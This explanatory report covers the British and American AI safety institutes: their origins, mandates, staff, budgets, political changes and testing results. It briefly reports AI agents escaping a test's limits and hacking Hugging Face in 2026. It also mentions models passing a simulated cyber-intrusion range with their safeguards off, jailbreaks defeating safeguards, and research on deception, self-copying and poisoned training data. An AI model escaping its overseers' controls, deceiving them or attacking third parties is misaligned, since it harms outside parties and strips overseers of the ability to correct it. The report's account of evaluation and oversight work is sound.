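# AI Safety Institutes: what they are asked to do, how they work together, and what they have achieved

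## What is an AI safety institute, and why did governments create them?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and studies the risks they pose. Britain launched the first in November 2023, the same week the United States announced its own. Most institutes have no legal power over AI developers. They ask a developer for access to a model, test it, and publish the results or pass them to ministers and the developer.

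The British body, UK AISI (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, the AI Security Institute since), published a good example of this work on 1 December 2026. Its staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company with valuable research, and had not planted a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security firm SpecterOps helped design it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, helped review it. Three models from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, were each given a computer on the network but no passwords, and were told to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. The newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to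 Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers ran the models with their protections against cyber misuse switched off, so the result does not describe the product that the public uses. No human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router made the attack easier than the designers intended. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. UK AISI had no power to give OpenAI orders. Even its access to models depends on developers' goodwill. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) had reported in September that two leading developers might keep new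 models from it.

### The basic terms

The British government's science office, GO-Science (2023), defined a *frontier model* as a general-purpose AI model that can do a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. As more capable models are released, a model that qualifies one year may no longer qualify the next.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British body's founding paper, specified that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, writing as the institute's director and chief technology officer, described automated sets of hundreds of questions, red-teaming (in which specialists probe a model as an attacker would), and trials that measure whether novices get further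 with a harmful task when AI helps them.

*Pre-deployment testing* means evaluating a model before its developer releases it, while there is still time to fix a fault or hold back the release. The British institute had done this at least once by early 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (AISI, 2024), which does not name the model.

*Safeguards* are the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering what it produces. Testers often want to know both what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards and how hard it is to get past them. Zero Energy addressed only the first question. On the second, UK AISI tested publicly available models in April 2024 and found that even basic "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting round safeguards, worked.

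A *system card* is a document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, risks and test results, usually when the model is released. If an institute tested the model, the public may learn what it found only from the developer's description. Institutes also withhold some findings because, as Ilott and Leung explained, test results often contain material too sensitive to publish.

### From a taskforce to two institutes

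In April 2023, the UK government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Ministers had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. When Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that June to chair the taskforce, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher who specialised in frontier AI. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

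In September 2023, the UK government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the taskforce said the researchers it had hired in 11 weeks had over 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years. Combined years are a crude measure of expertise, but the taskforce had started with one researcher who had three years of experience.

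In the same September report, Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or else AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, used the same argument and phrase to justify the world's first AI safety institute when he announced on 26 October that Britain would set it up. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the developers were testing their models for safety, that even they did not always understand what those models might become capable of, and that they were under pressure to build the best models fastest. He also said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

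A university or charity could have met most of these complaints, but not the last, because testing whether a model helps with, say, a chemical weapon takes knowledge that states keep secret. This is the best reason for putting the testers inside government rather than paying someone outside it.

A week later Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI poses significant risks. On the second day a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, without China, met with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss testing. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the outcome a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release.

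The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, is more cautious. Participants recognised that somebody should rigorously assess new models before and after deployment. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure outside evaluations take place, and planned to invest in their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. No company promised in the statement to hand over a specific model by a specific date.

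The two institutes were the more concrete result. On 1 November, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. The Department of Commerce placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's first tasks, according to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), were to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could study new risks. The Taskforce became the British institute the next day, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Its first job, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to have a testing process ready before the next generation of models arrived in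 2024. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed in 2024, and by that November Ilott and Leung counted ten such bodies, joined in an international network.

### The common type, and the bodies that fit it badly

Governments copied the idea of an AI safety institute before anyone had clearly defined it. The most useful early attempt at a definition is *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), which treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a common design. All three are part of government but have no regulatory powers. They are technical bodies built around specialist staff, and their mandate is confined to the safety of advanced AI.

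Araujo and colleagues found that the institutes in this group have three functions. *Research* means mainly practical, empirical work on how to measure and reduce risks. *Standards* means turning that work into guidelines and procedures that others can follow. *Cooperation* means working with companies, academics and other governments. Evaluations are part of all three. Researchers develop them, standards bodies can adopt them as shared methods, and governments can use the results to discuss AI in the same terms.

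The type is loose, even among the three institutes that define it. By October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial evaluations. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development, and Britain had left official standard-setting to a separate hub led by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Much of the description is therefore based on what the institutes planned to do.

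The European Union's AI Office fits this pattern least well. It has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU among the institutes, but it also enforces the AI Act across the European market. France gave innovation more weight than the first wave had. Singapore had turned an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, into its institute, and Canada had published very little about its plans, so Araujo and colleagues did not confidently classify either. They also left out a Chinese AI Safety Network because it seemed to have little government involvement.

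The lack of regulatory power is what most separates an institute from the AI Office. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from a developer, require it to reduce a serious risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. British ministers ruled out such powers in the founding paper, stating that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Ilott and Leung later wrote more bluntly that the tests are not "government safety certificates". If UK AISI finds a dangerous ability in a model, the developer still decides whether to release it, and ministers still decide whether to legislate. This is in some tension with the UK government press release from Bletchley, in which officials described a move away from leaving the judgement of safety solely to companies. The institute lets governments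 form their own view of a model's safety but gives them no say in its release.

Araujo and colleagues nonetheless saw advantages in having no regulatory powers. An institute that issues no licences and imposes no fines can stay small, hire specialists quickly and avoid much of the procedure and politics that surround a regulator. They also thought government status helped institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse may face tougher rules later. The voluntary arrangement would then depend partly on a credible threat of legislation.

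Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write common rules and methods, usually slowly, because they try to include everyone affected. Unlike safety institutes, they do not test whether a new model can break into a network. An institute can supply them with methods it has already tried on real models. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where the institute began inside a standards agency.

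Institutes differ even less from private evaluators, because both use much the same techniques. Irregular, a private company, ran its own cyber tests on GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that solved Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Taskforce relied on such organisations from the start, among them ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. A government body adds access to secret knowledge, accountability to the public, and independence from commercial pressure. That independence has limits, as ministers acknowledged in the founding paper that the institute's work would depend on access to the companies' systems, and they welcomed offers from companies to lend it staff.

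### Why expertise came before law

Sunak's answer to the risks he described was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and he said that Britain would always start from a presumption in favour of innovation. The founding paper gave a more practical reason, which was that companies, governments and academics knew very different amounts about advanced AI. Developers had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew, and competition law limited what they could tell one another. A trusted intermediary could narrow this gap, and its evidence could shape later rules. The case for learning first was credible, since the responsible department had employed only one specialist that summer.

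Critics immediately objected that learning about the risks first would delay protecting people from them. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the plan would identify problems but included no mechanism for limiting the harm, and that Sunak, having said companies should not mark their own homework, seemed content to let them continue. Unions and other critics warned that his light-touch approach was already failing to protect workers from exploitation, according to the Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023).

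The United States, the other founding government, also disagreed with Sunak about the right order. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) called American companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step" and said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing. She wanted Congress to legislate swiftly. Britain therefore created its institute instead of a law, at least for the time being, while the US government created one and asked for a law as well.

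Sunak's argument is strongest against detailed rules, such as a legal limit on an ability that nobody yet knows how to measure. It is much weaker against simple duties, such as requiring developers to hand over models for testing. Lawmakers could write that requirement without knowing what the models can do, and the testing would have produced the knowledge that Sunak said was missing. He also did not say what date or finding would end the wait. In May 2024, Hogarth was still warning in the AISI progress report that premature or excessively broad regulation could damage innovation. Six months later, under a new government, Ilott and Leung welcomed a plan to give the institute a statutory basis, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed.

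## What is the British institute asked to do, and with what resources?

In November 2026 UK AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). For most of its existence it has been a directorate, or internal division, of the science department. Ministers set its mandate in policy papers and press releases, and since 2023 they have changed its name, scope and department without passing a law.

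### The mandate

In the founding paper of November 2023, the UK government gave the institute three core functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The early evaluations were to cover four areas: misuse, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons; harm to society, including biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy; weaknesses in safeguards and security; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer constrain what a system does, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. The institute also took on the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner.

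The AI Security Institute's official mission is now shorter. According to its government web page, the institute exists to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks.

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's website listed seven examples of its research areas. Some are about what people might do with AI: how much models help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and how AI could sway people's views. Others are about the systems themselves. *Alignment* research covers how reliably a system behaves as its makers intend and how to improve that. *Control* research covers how people could still oversee a system safely if alignment has partly failed. Autonomy research measures whether models can do AI research unaided, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The last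 area is how society can withstand problems as critical sectors adopt AI. Lloyd (2025) also listed chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse in a parliamentary answer, *AI Security Institute*.

### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, added criminal misuse to the institute's work and renamed it the AI Security Institute. That day's UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child abuse. He also announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Ten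 days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public can download them.

The press release also said that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the objections. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, said the narrower approach could leave a range of harms unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such cases could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing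 downgrade" of ethical considerations.

Other critics had different complaints. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) focused on the defence partnership, warning that frontier models have security weaknesses that put national security at risk when defence bodies use them. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) argued that the institute was still too preoccupied with risk, and called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

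In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) mainly answered that the new name described priorities the team had always had. He added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's programme on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy. He also kept loss of control in scope, citing the warning in Bengio's report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

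The claim of continuity is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which included bias and discrimination in one of its four areas for evaluation. Sunak had also promised that the institute would examine social harms "like bias and misinformation". Freedom of speech was not among the 2023 priorities, so ministers gave up little by ruling it out. The institute also continued to study effects on society. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by its then director, describes a study of how AI persuades people, published in the journal *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants. The change was still a loss, though a narrower one than critics feared. Kyle's assurance that his department would look after bias now looks weaker, because the government abolished that department in July 2026 and its fact sheet on the reorganisation does not say where the two programmes he had named will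 go.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had made nearly the opposite complaint a year before the renaming. In early 2024 it concluded that the government's "apocalyptic concerns" about threats to human existence were exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. The peers wanted more attention to cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation. Their chair, Baroness Stowell, feared that Britain would miss an AI "goldrush" out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks". She also suspected that predictions of catastrophe, some of them from technology firms, could lead to rules that shut out smaller competitors.

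Kyle moved somewhat closer to the committee's position on cyberattacks and child abuse, but he kept the research on loss of control. Events in 2026 suggest he was right to do so. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) describes how, in July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The peers may still be right about the most extreme predictions, since neither this incident nor the others that year came close to threatening human existence, but AI systems acting outside their developers' control are no longer a far-off risk.

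### Staff

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026) put the institute's technical staff at over 100, up from one specialist in June 2023. A May 2026 New York Times article, carried by The Indian Express, put the workforce at roughly 100. Both figures probably count only technical staff, because the institute also employs people in policy, operations and strategy whom the department's figure leaves out. *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 announcement that it had hired one of the institute's managers, described growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff". That is plausible for the whole organisation but too vague to settle the total.

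The institute calls itself a startup inside government and recruits much like one. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Indian Express, which is high for a civil servant but low for a leading AI researcher. Many recruits turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars for what some call a government "tour of duty", a period of public service in a career spent mostly elsewhere. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who studied at Harvard, leads a red team there instead of working for a company in San Francisco. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

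Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among the institute's successes. But it means many of the people who test the companies' models have worked for those companies or may later. Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and its valuation was approaching $900 billion by May 2026.

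The institute also has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, which are funded by a programme worth over £1.5 billion. Other researchers use these machines too, so the sum should not be counted as part of the institute's budget.

### Money

Published figures for the institute's funding range from £60 million to £360 million, mostly because they cover different periods. The £100 million of April 2023 was start-up money for the Foundation Model Taskforce. Some of it may not have been for testing, because the taskforce was also meant to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen British AI. The department kept those two jobs when the rest of the taskforce became the institute. In the founding paper, ministers promised to give the institute the same amount each year as the taskforce's 2024–25 funding until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed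 the money.

The clearest figures are in the research budget that DSIT published for the years to 2029–30, which gave the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Ministers had planned a 9% cut, before inflation, followed by three years without a rise. The four-year total of £240 million dates from the government's June 2025 spending review, where it was part of £2 billion for a national AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In mid-2026 the institute's website was still advertising £66 million a year, although the planned figure had by then fallen to £60 million.

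The £360 million comes from the New York Times article, which described it as government money "backing" the institute and gave no period. It cannot be an annual budget. Planned spending from 2025–26 to 2029–30 totals £306 million, and my guess is that spending in earlier years accounts for the other £54 million. The article gave the £360 million alongside the roughly $10 million that the American centre would receive in 2026. The annual British budget was about $80 million at the article's exchange rate, or eight times the American one, which is a far smaller gap than the article's two figures suggest.

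In October 2026 the government reversed the planned squeeze. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, and John Healey, the chancellor, included it in his Budget, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, although it gave a three-year period for a smaller grant to another AI body in the same announcement. If the money covers the same four years as the £240 million, the average budget will rise from £60 million to £90 million a year. The total would then be £360 million, which matches the New York Times figure only by coincidence, because the newspaper printed it five months before the announcement.

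The announcement followed months of growing concern about security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury wants the institute to spend the money on testing, research and technical standards. The work on standards seems to widen the institute's job. The government also gave some related work to new bodies. The Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, and the wider package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

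### Grants and other work

The institute spends part of its money on other people's research. Its largest funding programme is the Alignment Project, launched in 2025 with £15 million. Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* lists Anthropic, Amazon and the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the partners. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* also names philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for high-risk research for the British government. The UK government offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and appointed an advisory board that included Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. In February 2026 the institute announced that the project was funding 60 pieces of research.

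The UK government opened a smaller Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, with £5 million for work to prevent misuse and protect critical systems from failure. Each project could receive up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

Ministers gave a reason for this kind of spending in 2023, when they wrote that evaluations alone could not make AI safe. A test can reveal that a model deceives its users, but researchers still have to find out how to stop it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless advise the institute against becoming a research funder. They regard its technical staff as its most critical asset and want them to concentrate on work that nobody else can do. The sums are modest beside a budget of £60 million a year, so the argument is about staff time. Beaumont wrote that the institute's funding programmes had attracted thousands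 of proposals, which take time to review. The case for leaving grants to ARIA or the research councils is reasonable, provided the institute's specialists still help to choose the topics.

Sharing the cost with AI companies also raises a question of independence. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, objected to a "clear conflict of interest" because ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his public post. Her letter was about ARIA in general and did not mention the Alignment Project, but ARIA and Anthropic both support it.

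Much of the institute's remaining work is for officials. Beaumont described exercises and briefings in 2025 that helped national security bodies and other parts of government plan for what future models might do and coordinate faster in a crisis. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and carries out joint studies with developers, such as one with Anthropic on how small amounts of corrupted training data can plant hidden faults in a model.

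### The move to the centre of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science department almost at once. Most of its work on science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and online safety went to the culture department. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines his own staff at No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, leads it (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). The new office also houses an AI Taskforce, separate from the taskforce of 2023, that is in charge of overall AI strategy.

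The institute changed directors at about the same time. Oliver Ilott, the first director, had left in 2025 for a more senior post in the science department, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced him as interim director. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell, a civil servant, joined as chief strategy officer, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. By 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell were both using the title of director in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

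Jade Leung is the institute's closest link to No. 10. She was already its chief technology officer when she became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, and she divided her time between the two jobs, as Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would be the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, is responsible for the institute. He attends Cabinet and divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. Onwurah's Commons committee continues to question him.

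Some peers expected the reorganisation to slow the institute down. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords such a change takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models. Ruth Anderson, replying for the government, pointed to Narayan's new role in the Cabinet. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. Within five months of the move, the institute had a permanent director, had been promised more money and had published its Zero Energy results.

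## What has become of the American institute?

The American institute has had three names since 2023, none of them chosen by Congress. Like the British institute, it has no law of its own to protect it, so the Trump administration could rewrite its instructions in 2025 and rename it again in 2026. In 2026 the White House also removed a director after four days, told the staff to stop publishing model assessments, and began to bring senior officials under its own direction.

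### The institute under Biden

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the US AI Safety Institute was to help carry it out. The institute was housed in NIST, an agency whose standards companies mostly adopt by choice. Industry already trusted NIST, but the agency had little money to spare and no authority over AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, led the institute from February 2024 to February 2025.

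In February 2024 the department launched one of the institute's early projects, a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profit groups that would work on guidelines for testing and safeguards. Developers that joined did not have to give anyone access to unreleased models, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to share major new models with the institute before and after release. OpenAI describes these agreements as voluntary and says it was among the first companies to sign with both the American and British institutes. The two institutes then tested models together before release, as NIST announced at the time.

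In November 2024 the institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. These departments have most of the weapons expertise needed for such testing.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute kept its old name for almost five more months.

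### New instructions

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) described this as a reform under Trump's direction and confirmed that the centre would stay inside the agency. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes Lutnick's explanation that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The complaint fits the old institute badly, since it never had the power to regulate or block anything.

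SSTI, an American science policy organisation, reprinted the department's new instructions. The version now on the centre's website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost the same. The table compares the instructions with the tasks and practice of the Biden years.

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
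| Standards | Help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry write voluntary standards |
| American models | Test under voluntary agreements, before and after release | Test under voluntary agreements, with unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
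| Foreign models | No specific task | Compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign ones, and look for backdoors and malign foreign influence |
| Other agencies | Lead the TRAINS Taskforce | Develop and run evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies |
| Other governments | Work with partner institutes on shared methods | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and ensure US dominance of international standards |
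| AI-generated content | Help develop standards for authenticating it | No specific task |

Much of the daily work continued. The institute kept its voluntary agreements, its host agency, its cooperation with security departments and some important staff. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined under Biden, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

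The American government dropped "safety" from its institute's name, as Britain had four months earlier, but the two governments narrowed their institutes' work differently. Kyle kept loss of control within the British institute's remit. The American instructions do not mention it, and the phrase "demonstrable risks" seems meant to discourage work on dangers that nobody has yet observed. However, the instructions' list of example risks is open-ended, and the centre did take up loss of control after AI agents escaped their tests in the summer of 2026.

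The larger change is that the centre must now assess Chinese models while also working for American dominance of the standards for judging models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told it to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". These instructions might tempt the centre to make Chinese models look bad, but its published work gives some reassurance. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that this new Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, and potentially harder to hijack than its Chinese rivals.

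### More agreements, and standards for agents

In May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, in addition to those with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a handful. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other departments could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

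The centre's other main work is on standards, increasingly for AI *agents*, which carry out tasks by taking many steps on their own. In early 2026 NIST announced an initiative meant to ensure that agents can act securely for their users and work with one another. It also published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on testing language models and agents with standard sets of questions and tasks, and invited comments until 31 March. An agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, lets the centre support evaluations of AI products that agencies may buy. The agreement could be important because it gives firms that want federal customers a reason to follow NIST's guidance, which is not binding.

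### Two directors and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House forced him out four days into the job. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that some officials put this down to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head of the centre as well.

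The centre took its announcement of the May agreements off its website within weeks. The Wall Street Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on advanced AI. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and in July Financial Express still listed all five companies as working with the centre.

The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The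 order did not put CAISI, which had been testing such models for almost two years, in charge of any of this.

About a week later, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. The centre went on testing models and advising other agencies. Some officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, and they saw the halt in publishing as a bid for control.

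There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. The British institute holds back findings for that reason. But officials can remove dangerous details from a report and still publish the rest. The halt also came from people who were competing with the centre for authority over testing, which makes it harder to believe that security was the only reason.

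CAISI still published some reports after June. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Six days later, it and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both reports assessed Chinese models and included American models only for comparison.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He demanded reasons for the changes of director, the deleted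 announcement and the blocked reports, and complained that the centre no longer published findings on Chinese censorship. The two July summaries support this complaint, since neither covers the subject. His letter is less reliable on Fall, whom it describes as "ousted" based on press reports, because the department had confirmed only that Fall had left.

The secrecy extended beyond the centre's reports. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. By then the White House had reportedly finished its voluntary framework for evaluating models, but had not said publicly what it contained or when companies would start using it.

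OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also supported the centre. In June the company called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its executives talked to officials about preserving the centre's power. OpenAI may well value good testing, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer a civilian office it knew well over security agencies that might delay a release.

### The budget

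Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal government technology. Transformer reported that the centre is splitting the loan across two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

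Comparisons with the British institute's budget differ because some leave out the American institute's loan. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, counting only the $10 million appropriation. Transformer wrote that the British institute had "almost six times" as much, which fits a comparison of $15 million, including the loan, with the £66 million (about $88 million) that the British institute received in 2025–26. Both ratios are sound, but they will soon be out of date. If Britain spreads its extra £120 million over four years, its institute will have about $120 million a year, or 12 times the American appropriation.

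The British body also has more than three times the staff, by Transformer's count. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", because the people it needs can earn far more in industry. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, thought it needed closer to $100 million.

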